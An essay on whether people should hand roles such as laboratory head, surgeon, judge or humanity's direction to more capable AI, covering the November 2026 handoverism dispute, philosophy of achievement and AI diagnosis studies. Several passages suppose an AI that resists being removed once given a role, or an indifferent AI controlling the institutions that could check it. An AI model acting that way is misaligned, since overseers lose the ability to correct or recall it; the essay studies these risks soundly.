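# Whether people should hand roles they value to more capable AI

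## What it means to hand over a role

The head of a research laboratory decides which questions her group pursues, whom it hires, how it spends its money and when it gives up on a project. Suppose a company offers her an AI that would make all of these decisions better than she does. The group would make more discoveries and waste less on dead ends if the AI ran it. She may want that very much and still wonder whether she should step aside.

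Doctors, judges and ministers may soon have the option of handing their roles to AI. People who build and study AI have also begun to argue over a far larger transfer, in which humanity as a whole lets AI systems set its course. These transfers are usually called handover, which means giving an AI the final say in a role, so that no person routinely makes or overrules the decisions. Many in the industry expect superintelligence soon, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and this prospect has turned an academic question into a public dispute.

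What the laboratory head should do depends on what her role is for, whether the AI really is better at it, and whether people could take the role back if the arrangement went wrong. Where a role carries power over other people, it also matters who has the right to give it away and whether those people's interests will still count afterwards. She cannot make much progress on these questions until she knows exactly what she would be handing over.

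### Tasks and roles

A role is a standing position with duties, discretion and people who depend on whoever holds it, whereas a task ends when the work is done. Running a laboratory involves hundreds of tasks, such as statistical analyses and draft grant applications, but someone could do every one of them without running the laboratory, because its head also decides which tasks to do. She can decide that a grant is not worth having, or notice that the group has spent a year on a question that no longer matters. When a published result turns out to be wrong, the journal writes to her. A doctoral student she promised four years of support has a claim on her that he does not have on the software she uses.

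Even a task involves decisions, and people already leave many of them to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the example of his own session with Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. He says that of course the AI has some decision-making power, since that is what the session consists of. But he set the job and can stop it.

A task can grow into a role. An AI that runs the laboratory's microscope for an afternoon is doing a task. If it runs the microscope for five years and decides whose samples go first, while researchers plan their careers around the queue, it holds a role, even if the contract describes it as a task. In software development, AI has already moved some way from tasks towards a role. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote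 in its stock market listing papers that Claude, its AI model, had produced over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. That figure measures tasks, while whether people at Anthropic still hold the role of developing its models depends on who chose what to build, who could have refused the result, and whether anyone would have noticed if it had been the wrong thing to build. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one leading model after another with full autonomy but, as The Straits Times points out, he did not say how much autonomy would be safe.

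A role can also be lost gradually, with no handover on any particular day. The head delegates the budget in March and the shortlisting of applicants in June, each time for a good reason, and two years later she chairs meetings at which she has nothing to decide. This is a form of disempowerment, the sudden or gradual loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears gradual disempowerment on a large scale. In remarks reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he imagines people no longer understanding finance, politics or science within five to twenty years. Humans could still hold every seat in governments and parliaments when that happens.

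### How much passes to the AI

In the mildest arrangement, the AI advises. It recommends closing the protein project and gives reasons, and the head reads them and decides. She keeps the role and can reject bad advice before it does damage. How well she checks the AI depends on how carefully she considers its advice. A head who has accepted the last two hundred recommendations without reading past the first line does little more than sign the letters.

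In a larger transfer, the AI acts and a person can overrule it. It sends orders, changes shifts and moves money unless she steps in. This is more demanding than receiving advice because the AI doesn't wait for her answer, so she has to learn of a decision in time and understand it well enough to object. She can manage this with three decisions a week, but with four hundred a day she will look only at the handful that another program flags, and no human will have considered the rest. Whether such an arrangement already amounts to a handover depends on whether anyone actually uses the power to overrule, which the organisation chart doesn't show.

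Beyond that point the AI decides and people review its record afterwards. The university's board might meet each spring, look at the year's results, and either renew the arrangement or appoint a human head again. This is a full handover, because nobody checks each decision before it takes effect. A review can catch a pattern, such as repeatedly dropping slow projects, but it comes too late for a researcher the AI dismissed the previous June. The board keeps recall, the practical ability of people to take a role back after a handover. Recall requires more than a contract clause. Someone must still be able to do the job, and the AI must be unable or unwilling to prevent the change.

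In the most complete handover, the AI holds the role and nobody can remove it. A charter might state this openly. More probably, a laboratory's board would discover it after the last people who knew how to run the laboratory had retired and nobody dared to interrupt work that nobody understood. Human institutions offer few parallels. The closest is a judge with life tenure, but a legislature can usually remove her for misconduct, and she will eventually retire or die, which an AI need not do.

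The further the transfer goes, the more alignment matters, which is the degree to which an AI's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. If a badly aligned AI only advises the head of a laboratory, an attentive head may notice that the advice is slanted. But once the AI has been given the role irrevocably, the laboratory's policy will have the same slant from then on.

The AI's competence nonetheless creates a real pull towards the far end. If the AI decides better than the head does, she will on average make matters worse by overruling it. The override is useful when the AI has missed something or has the wrong aims, but she may be unable to tell those cases from the ones in which she is mistaken. With a superintelligence, she would be mistaken in most disagreements. So the evidence that persuades her to let the AI act at all also counts against keeping the override. Through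 steps that each look sensible, someone who only wanted a good adviser can reason her way to accepting an AI that nobody can remove.

### From a laboratory to a species

A retired chemist with a bench in her garage is deciding whether to hand her research to an AI. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason that bear on her choice. An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone to want an outcome, whoever brings it about. For example, if her compound would cure a disease, somebody should find that cure. An agent-relative reason belongs to a particular person because of her own projects, ties or duties. The chemist has worked on this compound for thirty years and would like to finish the work herself. How much that should weigh against a quicker cure depends on what the work is for. The laboratory head also has reasons of both kinds, but while nobody works under the chemist or has to obey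 her, the laboratory head's students and funders will bear some of the consequences of her choice.

An office, such as that of a judge, minister or legislator, is a role that someone holds on behalf of others and that carries authority over them. A judge who does the job badly cannot justify keeping it by saying that she loves it. If she tires of it she may resign, but she may not hand it to a friend, however capable, and so she may not hand it to an AI either. Because her rulings bind people who never agreed to them, she needs legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions, which is distinct from skill in making them. An AI could sentence offenders more consistently than any human judge and still lack that right. Measuring its performance would not settle whether or how it could acquire it.

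At the largest scale, the role is setting the direction of humanity. No person or body holds it now, so nobody can resign from it, and a transfer would bind everyone alive and everyone born later. There would also be no outside board to review the arrangement. This is why people who worry about the largest handover worry about indifference as well as malice. An indifferent AI would have no hostility to people, but would give their interests no weight of their own. If it ran a single laboratory, it would sooner or later come into conflict with employment law or the police, but an AI in charge of everything would control those too.

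Handoverism is the view that humanity will, or should, let AI set its direction while humans live on. People often predict this without endorsing it. Elon Musk, for example, has predicted for years that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this belief because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it good. Ball wants them to reject it. The published version of his lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), is about how people can keep control of their institutions.

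The blogger Scott Alexander offers a clear example of the claim that people should hand over roles. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reports with some dismay that Alexander wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people would need to give it only one instruction: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Someone can accept this conditional claim and still oppose every handover on offer, because no existing system meets the condition or because nobody could verify that one did. Successionism, the view that AI may rightly replace humanity even if humans die out, goes further than handoverism.

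If people hand laboratories, hospitals and ministries to AI, each for good local reasons, they may also hand over the direction of society, the largest transfer, without anyone having proposed it.

### The dispute of November 2026

These differences of degree and scale became obvious in late November 2026, mostly because people arguing about handing power to AI ignored them. On 25 November the American news outlet Axios published Madison Mills's report on a rift among the heads of AI companies, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Mills (2026) wrote that rival executives were pushing back against the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees agree humans will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should, provided they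 can do it safely. By her account, they reason that once an AI has demonstrably become better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing it control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters compare handing over control to giving up driving when the statistics favour driverless cars.

The report does not give the number of employees who hold the view, and "some" could mean a dozen people or most of the company. Mowshowitz calls the framing uncharitable at best and adds that "top AI executives" in the story is largely code for a talking point that often comes from OpenAI, a direct competitor.

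Mills also collected public remarks by Amodei. Speaking to *The New York Times* in February 2026 about "life-critical, safety-critical cases", Amodei said that people really want to "turn it over" to AI, though society would need time to adapt. In science, professors usually direct graduate students, but in November 2024 he said that "the AI systems will be the PIs, will be the leaders", giving orders to humans and to other AI systems. A PI, or principal investigator, heads a research group, so this is almost exactly the laboratory head's case. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sketches a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He had also argued that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said, in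 the same report, that in "many cases" people will want to remain in control even though an AI would decide better.

Only one of these statements, the remark on life-critical cases, expresses a wish. The one about research leaders is a prediction, the one about the economy is a possibility he raised, and the one about weapons depends on what adversaries do. The phrase "turn it over" could describe nearly any degree of transfer, from an autopilot that the pilot can switch off to a hospital with no doctor in charge.

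Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI systems, and wrote that people should never trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei compared rule by AI with autocracy, arguing that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI. He distinguished this from letting an AI complete a particular task from beginning to end, about which his view was mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists his examples as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought automation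 was clearly desirable in many such cases and likely to save lives, but he would consider slowing or stopping it where it threatened jobs too abruptly or where AI was building more powerful AI.

The company had already told Axios that Amodei has often argued in public for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. An Axios spokesperson told *Newsweek* that the outlet stood by its report.

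Much of the Axios report and of Amodei's reply can be true together. Amodei denied the headline, which was about "surrendering human free will", but the first sentence of the report was about "some decision-making power". Someone can sincerely deny the headline and still think that an AI should make the final decisions in an intensive care unit.

His own distinction between governing a society and completing a task has a gap in the same place. It leaves out most of the positions people hold, such as physician or laboratory head. His earlier remarks on life-critical cases and AI research leaders concern such roles, and The Straits Times notes that the reply did not address those remarks. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he allowed that people may want to take part in some activities even where AI does them better, so as to keep their understanding of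 important matters and their grip on them. He also held that society, governments, companies and individuals should decide together what to automate, rather than leaving it to any single body, but this leaves open which roles should be handed over.

If the training described in the company's statement about Claude works, an AI in charge of a laboratory would let people remove it. But people would still need the will to take the role back and someone competent to fill it.

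Amodei's rivals spoke almost entirely about handovers at the largest scale. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had written on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control and voice in that future was "a terrible sales pitch". At a conference the same month he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei used the same phrase about AI governance, so their stated positions on that question coincide. Amodei complained that his competitors repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate work, as his do. According to Constantin, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei on this. The complaint has merit because "human control" can describe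 anything from a person who makes every decision to a board that meets once a year.

The journalist Garrison Lovely challenges Amodei's distinction between automating tasks and governing. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with the project of replacing people with machines, which nobody voted for. If he is right, automating enough tasks is a way of governing, and Amodei cannot treat it as harmless. The objection is weak when applied to a single cancer drug, but much stronger when applied to an entire economy, where many private decisions to automate would together settle how everyone lives.

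Others doubted that Amodei meant what he wrote. He had insisted that no careful reader of his essays and interviews could reasonably conclude that he favoured rule by AI. The opening of that sentence appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). On 5 December Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that the conclusion is reasonable, given Amodei's writing and the much more explicit statements of other leaders at Anthropic. Williams defines handoverism more narrowly than is usual, as the belief that humanity *should* give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. He considers this belief mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation and has many members in AI companies. He cites an estimate by the writer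 Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Such a figure depends heavily on what counts as support, since far more people would presumably accept AI control of air traffic than an AI sovereign.

By that narrow definition, the remarks in Axios fall well short of showing that Amodei is a handoverist. Someone can want AI to make life-critical decisions and still want elected governments to be able to take them back, and someone can predict that AI will lead research and still regret it. What his colleagues say is evidence about the company's culture and only indirectly about him. Mowshowitz, who has followed Amodei's public statements for years, finds the denial consistent with all of them. The closest thing to a contrary document he could find was a 2023 company slide that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that the company had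 fully approved it. Williams has a better case that Amodei's views lead toward handover. Someone who expects AI to lead research, and wants it to take over wherever lives are at stake, has accepted many handovers of roles, and a promise that people will keep the government includes no account of how they would take those roles back.

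## What the role is for: its results or the doing of it

The Anthropic employees in the Axios report thought it irrational to refuse control to an AI that had proved better than people. Applied to a single role, such as a surgeon's, their reasoning has three steps:

1. The role exists for the people it serves.
2. Those people would do better if the AI held it.
3. Whoever cares about those people should therefore want the AI to hold it.

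If this is right, a surgeon who cares about her patients should step aside. The argument is hard to resist because it relies on a motive that good surgeons already have. A surgeon who accepts that the AI is better but keeps operating seems to put herself ahead of her patients.

Even if someone has shown that an AI is better, which can be difficult, the surgeon can still question the claim about what her role is for. Surgery exists for patients, but it has also given her a skill that took fifteen years to learn, a team she trusts and much of her sense of who she is. The argument leaves these things out, and she needs to know whether she should too.

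### Whose reasons count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a test, which goes back to the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, for telling agent-neutral reasons from agent-relative ones. Write down the general principle behind a reason, with p standing for any person and A for any action, and look at the condition that follows "if":

- If A will save a patient's life, p has a reason to promote A.
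- If A will save the life of p's own patient, p has a reason to promote A.

Only the principle about p's own patient has a condition that refers to p, so it gives an agent-relative reason, while the principle about any patient gives an agent-neutral one.

The stepping-aside argument needs only principles whose conditions don't mention p, the person in the role. The condition "whoever cares about those people" covers the surgeon, her rival at another hospital and a stranger who reads about the case, so they all have the same reason to want the AI to operate. The surgeon's training and her love of the work cannot affect the conclusion, because the premises don't refer to her.

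In his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel illustrates the difference with two examples. If he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, because pain is bad whatever the sufferer cares about. If he badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, he has a reason to practise that may be just as strong, but other people have little reason to care whether he does. The ambition matters because he adopted it, and it gives reasons only to someone who has it.

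A strict utilitarian could reply to Nagel that if his playing Beethoven's sonatas doesn't make the world better, he has no reason to learn them and should lose the desire. Nagel accepts that this position is consistent but finds it implausible because, as far as he can see, its only support is the aim of removing every personal point of view from ethics.

He allows people to pursue their own aims at other people's expense only "to some extent", and he doesn't say how far. For example, if you have the only dose of painkiller and you're injured alongside a stranger who is in much worse pain, he thinks you should give it to the stranger.

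### A surgeon and an amateur

Suppose 3% of the surgeon's patients die after a certain operation, and only 1% would die if the AI operated. If she performs it two hundred times a year, four more patients will die each year because she kept the job. She may have excellent reasons for loving the work, but they cannot justify those deaths.

The argument's first step, that the work exists for the people it serves, is false of a postman who spends his evenings on a number theory problem that an AI could solve quickly. His work serves nobody. He also doesn't need to step aside for the AI to do the work. When a surgeon removes a gallbladder, the AI can't perform that operation, but anyone who needs the postman's theorem can get it from the AI while he keeps working on it.

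Most roles are partly for their results and partly for the doing. If the head of a laboratory finds a drug two years later than an AI would have, patients she will never meet go without it for those two years. If she finishes a catalogue of beetles two years late, the delay harms hardly anyone. How much of the work she may keep for herself depends on both how much the delay harms others and how much doing the work is worth to her.

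### Getting the answer from a machine

She would lose achievement, among other things. Gwen Bradford, who wrote a book on the subject, defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that results in a product. The product need not be worth anything. Bradford (2016) points out in *Featured Philosop-her* that being on top of Everest has no value in itself, and that reaching the summit by helicopter is hardly an achievement, but climbing there is. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, though not for most people. Bradford thinks achievement is valuable because difficult work exercises reason and will together, two capacities she considers deeply characteristic of human beings.

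A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who gains the knowledge in a dissertation by swallowing a magic pill. This person knows as much as the dissertation's writer but has achieved nothing. An AI that printed out the proof would likewise give the postman the knowledge without the achievement, so he has good reason not to use it.

The reviewer also doubts that effort fully explains what makes something an achievement. Some poets seem to write superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without using willpower, and it is unclear how Bradford's account could count those poems as achievements for them. If they are achievements, then part of what people value is that the work came from them, however easily, and they can't regain that by working very hard to tidy up a machine's idea.

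Bradford's account of achievement does not help the surgeon justify keeping her job. The surgeon's operations are achievements by any standard, but Bradford grants that obligations to other people often give stronger reasons than achievement does. The account does explain what the surgeon loses by giving up her role and why she may reasonably mind.

Many people will keep their jobs and still lose some of this. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, describe workers who stay on but can no longer claim much of the result as their achievement. They weigh four things: how valuable the output is, how far the person rather than luck brought it about, what it took in effort, time or training, and whether the person chose to do it. They argue that automation tends to erode all of these except choice. Workers who maintain the machines move to the edge of production,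 like a band's road crew. Those who follow a machine's instructions, such as warehouse pickers on a route set by an algorithm, also give up judgement. People who direct the machines keep the most, but even they can lose their claim to the result. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, made moves that surprised its designers. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the designers were not, in any meaningful sense, responsible for those moves. *Artificial achievements* (2023) goes further and argues that the victory was the program's own achievement by Bradford's criteria.

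Something similar has now happened in theoretical computer science. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. Since the 1990s computer scientists had known an algorithm that finds one in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The paper gives a linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices, which settled a question that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention".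 The researchers' own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

Checking and simplifying a proof of that kind is difficult and takes expertise, so by Bradford's definition it is an achievement, but it is the kind a very good referee makes. The people who did it said openly that the idea, which would once have made a career, was not theirs. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper from the same month on finding the shortest routes through a network, acknowledges help from two OpenAI models with some of the proofs and with the writing. That help is closer to what a gifted research assistant might once have given, so the two papers' human authors did quite different jobs.

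Anyone who only wanted the algorithm has no complaint, since it exists and works. And the loss, if there is one, may not last. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that Danaher and Nyholm's thesis is ambiguous, and that on its weak version automation may merely cause achievement gaps to appear, which is compatible with people finding new achievements elsewhere, for instance in choosing which problems deserve an answer. Danaher and Nyholm can partly reply that someone who redirects her effort to less valuable work still achieves less. But it is far from obvious that choosing problems is less valuable than solving them, and in mathematics many people would say it is more valuable, though an AI may learn to do that too.

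Research is mixed on how sharing work with AI affects people's motivation. According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, writers who are passive in the early creative stage can be less satisfied and produce worse work, and the strongest writers may suffer most. *From humans to AI* cites a finding that people who worked with an AI, unlike those who worked with another person, gained no significant creative confidence or motivation. But *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching made students more motivated.

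These results are compatible if the effect depends on which part of the work the AI takes. A student with an AI tutor still has to learn, while a writer who receives a finished outline has lost the part she may have liked best. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites supporting research in which employees found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. Because all these people still had a part in the work, the studies offer the surgeon some evidence about operating beside an AI but little about no longer operating at all.

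### What else a job provides

A job provides more than achievement. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four goods besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. People can have some of these without the rest. A lonely gravedigger makes an important contribution without achieving excellence or recognition. The young Karl Marx achieved excellence in working through difficult ideas, but he was lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether he would ever contribute anything.

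The AI's arrival affects the surgeon's four goods differently. She might keep her colleagues and some of the respect, and she could go on perfecting her technique on a simulator, if she could bear to. But her contribution depends on results. As long as she loses three patients in a hundred and the AI would lose one, each operation she insists on doing gives the patient worse odds, so she can't go on contributing by continuing to operate. *Good Work* argues that in most cases people will want goods such as self-realisation at work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is true of the surgeon, her own reasons for choosing medicine now give her reason to leave the operating theatre.

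A surgeon who gives up her role to a more capable AI can reasonably ask the hospital or the state for income, time and a way into other work, but she can't ask her patients to accept a higher risk of death so that she can stay fulfilled. Gheaus and Herzog hold that a just labour market should not take away people's ability to realise goods such as excellence and company, whether in their jobs or elsewhere. They think paid work matters so much partly because it takes up most people's time and few can afford to do without it. A surgeon who leaves with a pension and free weeks can look for these goods elsewhere, but one who leaves with debts and takes a job in a call centre loses both the work and the time to replace it.

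The postman needs much less from mathematics, because his job already gives him a living and company. Excellence is the only one of the four that he looks for in number theory, and he can still improve at it when an AI is better than he is.

### Obstacles people choose

Some activities are not improved by a more efficient method. The philosopher Bernard Suits, quoted in The Marginalian (2026), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Every game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a small ball into a hole in the ground. The rules forbid the efficient way of reaching it, walking over and dropping the ball in, and the players accept the rules because otherwise there would be no golf. Suits observed that anywhere else people would think it irrational to adopt worse means on purpose. Thomas Hurka argues in *Games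 and the Good*, a symposium with John Tasioulas, that since the goal of a game is trivial, the game's value lies entirely in the process.

Chess supports this view. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and by the time Magnus Carlsen won the title in 2013, a program on an ordinary laptop could have beaten him. People still play chess and follow the human championship. Players train with chess programs for hours a day, but consulting one during a game is cheating, much as riding a bicycle would be for a marathon runner.

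The Go champion Lee Sedol had won eighteen world titles when AlphaGo beat him four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, telling reporters that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm describe his mood as despair. Go still posed the same obstacles as before AlphaGo, and he could have gone on overcoming them. But he seems to have wanted to be the best as well as to play, and for most of his life he never had to choose between the two. One retirement is weak evidence about Go players in general, many of whom kept playing, but it shows that an AI can take away the point of an activity for one person and leave it intact for another.

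The postman has a version of Lee's problem. While nobody knew the proof, hard thinking was the only way to get it. Now that an AI can produce it at once, the hard thinking is an unnecessary obstacle that he can keep only by not looking at the answer, so his research has become a game in Suits's sense. He may not mind, since plenty of people enjoy a crossword whose solution is at the back of the newspaper. But if he hoped to be the first to know something true, avoiding the answer won't make that possible again, and he would be right to say he has lost something, even though nobody has stopped him from doing anything.

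Jack Despain Zhou's essay of November 2026 is about losses of this kind. In one of his examples, a friend who had never competed at the video game Pokémon Blue asked Claude to improve the game's tool-assisted speedrun, and within a couple of days he held the world record. People who make these speedruns try to finish a game as fast as possible. They had always used software to enter every button press, but had worked out the route themselves. Watching this, Zhou felt, as he had on several other occasions, "I don't want this." Speedrunners could ban AI, as chess players did, but it may be hard to catch someone who used it in private.

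Another of his examples is less like a game. He went to a presentation and found the slides full of words that Claude had evidently written. The slides may have been better for it, but he had gone to hear that particular person, so for him the speaker's own words were part of the result. Zhou is proud of his own prose for a related reason. He says its cadence "belonged to nobody at all before I built it".

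The stepping-aside argument has a problem even on its own terms, because it assumes that people can judge how well a role serves them without considering who holds it. That is true of gallbladder surgery, where most patients would take the better odds whoever operates. It is much less true of a eulogy, a letter to a friend or a talk by a writer the audience admires. An AI might improve every sentence of these and still serve the audience worse.

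### Projects that shape a life

For some people a role is more than a source of achievement or company, because they have built their lives around it. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about such projects in a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that one ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. *Against commitment* (Venkatesh, 2022) quotes a passage in which he called it absurd to demand that a man should "just step aside from his own project and decision" when a utilitarian calculation requires it. The calculation Williams had in mind depends partly on other people's projects, and today it might depend on a company's release of a new AI model.

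One of Bernard Williams's examples is George, a chemist who opposes chemical warfare and turns down a job in a weapons laboratory. His family needs the money, and the person who will take the job instead will do more dangerous work than George would have done. In the companion example, an army captain is about to execute twenty prisoners but offers to release nineteen if a traveller named Jim will shoot the other. Williams thought that Jim should shoot. So he didn't believe that people may always put their deepest commitments first, and he would not have told the surgeon to keep operating. He objected that utilitarianism requires people to treat every project, from the beginning, as something to drop whenever that would produce better results. He thought that a person with this attitude was never committed to the project.

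A surgeon can therefore accept the mortality figures, resign, and still feel that something terrible has happened to her, without being confused. The argument for stepping aside may be right about what she should do, but it doesn't explain why resigning would be a loss to her, so a hospital that relied on it alone might mistake her grief for vanity.

Venkatesh thinks that people should regard their projects as dispensable, mainly because nobody pursues a project alone. Practising medicine requires drugs, patients and the labour of the many people who produce what a doctor uses and eats. He argues that several moral principles besides utilitarianism therefore require her to be willing to give the project up. This is persuasive for the surgeon, whose project involves operating on other people, but less so for the postman. Venkatesh would point out that the postman also depends on an economy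 that leaves him free in the evenings, but nobody is worse off because of how he spends them.

Whether the surgeon should let the AI operate depends a good deal on exactly what her project is. Bernard Williams called the projects that give someone a reason to go on living "ground projects", and *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* notes that in his account they may be altruistic. If she has lived so that children with heart defects should survive, she carries out her project by letting the AI operate, but if she has lived to be the one who saves them, letting it operate ends her project. Many surgeons have probably never had to ask which they wanted.

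### Being glad to go

Some people will not feel any of this as a loss. A doctor may be relieved to hand over her work, and a scientist may be delighted to see her field's problems solved, no matter what solves them. Nagel holds that personal projects give reasons only to the person who has them. If the surgeon no longer wants to operate, then, her projects give her no reason to stay that could weigh against the patients' gain. Nagel says a person may give up values of this kind altogether, as "a choice of self-transcendence", though he thinks nothing requires it.

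But she cannot simply give up what she owes other people. Nagel distinguishes reasons that come from a person's own projects from reasons that come from other people's claims on her, such as promises, and she cannot set aside the second kind at will. A laboratory head who is overjoyed to retire still owes her doctoral student the support she promised him.

People can also be glad to give up a role for reasons that have little to do with what they want. A surgeon finishing her third night shift in a row might gladly give up her job, but if she would want it back after two weeks of sleep, her relief is a reason to change the rota rather than to replace her. Staff under pressure may also say they are glad when they aren't, so a manager who has already bought a system learns very little when they say they are comfortable with it.

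Lowered expectations are harder to detect, because the person is sincere. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a wish that has shrunk to fit what seems available. The usual example is the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster, who made the fable central to *Sour Grapes* (1983), distinguished this from deliberately changing one's desires. The fox does not notice what he is doing, whereas someone who knows she will never be a concert pianist and sets about learning to love chamber music does so knowingly. Zhou's own experience may be an example of an adaptive preference. In an earlier essay, *Chabuduo World*, he wrote that his artistic skills would forever remain minimal, partly because of AI. Looking back in 2026, he counted this among the things he did not want.

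One way to test someone's gladness at giving up a role is to ask whether it would remain without its suspected cause. The surgeon might ask herself whether she would still want to leave if she were rested, if refusing would not harm her career and if she were still the best at what she does. If she would want to stay if she were better than the AI, she may want to leave because her patients would do better with it. But it is a warning sign if she has also begun to say that surgery was never very interesting.

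The same scrutiny applies to reluctance. The surgeon's love of operating also grew out of her circumstances, including her salary, the deference of junior staff and the fifteen years of training she would hate to have wasted. If a feeling's origins were enough to discredit it, they would discredit her attachment as well as her relief.

How much a person's gladness at giving up a role matters depends on how much of the decision is hers. A postman who has had enough of number theory can stop, even if he is only tired, and take it up again later. An exhausted surgeon should probably go if her patients would be safer with the AI, though her exhaustion is a bad reason to leave. A person's feelings count most in work like the beetle catalogue, where others lose little if she stays. She would do well to decide after a long holiday, while she still remembers how to do the job.

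## Finding out whether the AI does the role better

The surgeon's case for leaving depended on knowing that the death rate was 3% for her patients and 1% for the AI's. A real hospital would have to estimate those rates by letting the AI operate and counting the deaths, and with two hundred patients a year the count is unreliable. A surgeon whose true rate is 3% should expect six deaths in a year, but she has about a 6% chance of two or fewer, which would make her look at least as good as the AI. Whoever assigns the patients can distort the comparison further by sending the AI the healthier ones.

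Even an accurate death rate is only an average, and a patient could reasonably refuse the system with the lower rate. Suppose two AIs each lose 1% of their patients. One loses people so ill that a good surgeon would probably have lost them too. The other is almost perfect except that it always misreads an unusual arrangement of the bile ducts, so any surgeon would have saved the people it kills. The hospital would also want to know whether the AI handles the same problem the same way each time, and how it handles a case unlike any in its training, such as a patient with a new kind of implant.

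Part of a surgeon's role produces no figures. She decides when a frail man of ninety is better off without an operation, tells the family when things go badly, trains her successors and reports a colleague who comes to work drunk. A test of how well she operates leaves all of this out. People who say that an AI does a role better than a person have usually measured only some of its tasks, and how much they have missed varies a good deal between roles.

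### Diagnosis

The most striking comparison in medicine so far is a Microsoft study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors who discuss a case. According to 凤凰网, one doctor ranks the three most likely diseases, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third challenges the diagnosis the others favor. The other two watch the cost and check the work. In one example, a patient had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disorders, while MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with an old gastric bypass and a diet with hardly any fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

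The hard cases were 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier paper on the project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how researchers turned them into step-by-step encounters, in which the doctor or the AI starts from a short summary and must request each further finding or test before committing to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI was right in 83% of these cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical cases, from a dataset of American emergency department visits, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

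The gap on the hard cases overstates the AI's advantage. Specialists or whole teams normally handle such patients, and as 凤凰网 points out, the study did not include them. The human score also depends heavily on the conditions. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that in the 2025 version of the test, 21 generalists working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues solved only 19.9% of the cases. Doctors with reference materials did nearly twice as well, and doctors who could consult a specialist would presumably do even better. The 33-point gap on typical cases is more relevant to a hospital thinking about its generalists, and it is still very large.

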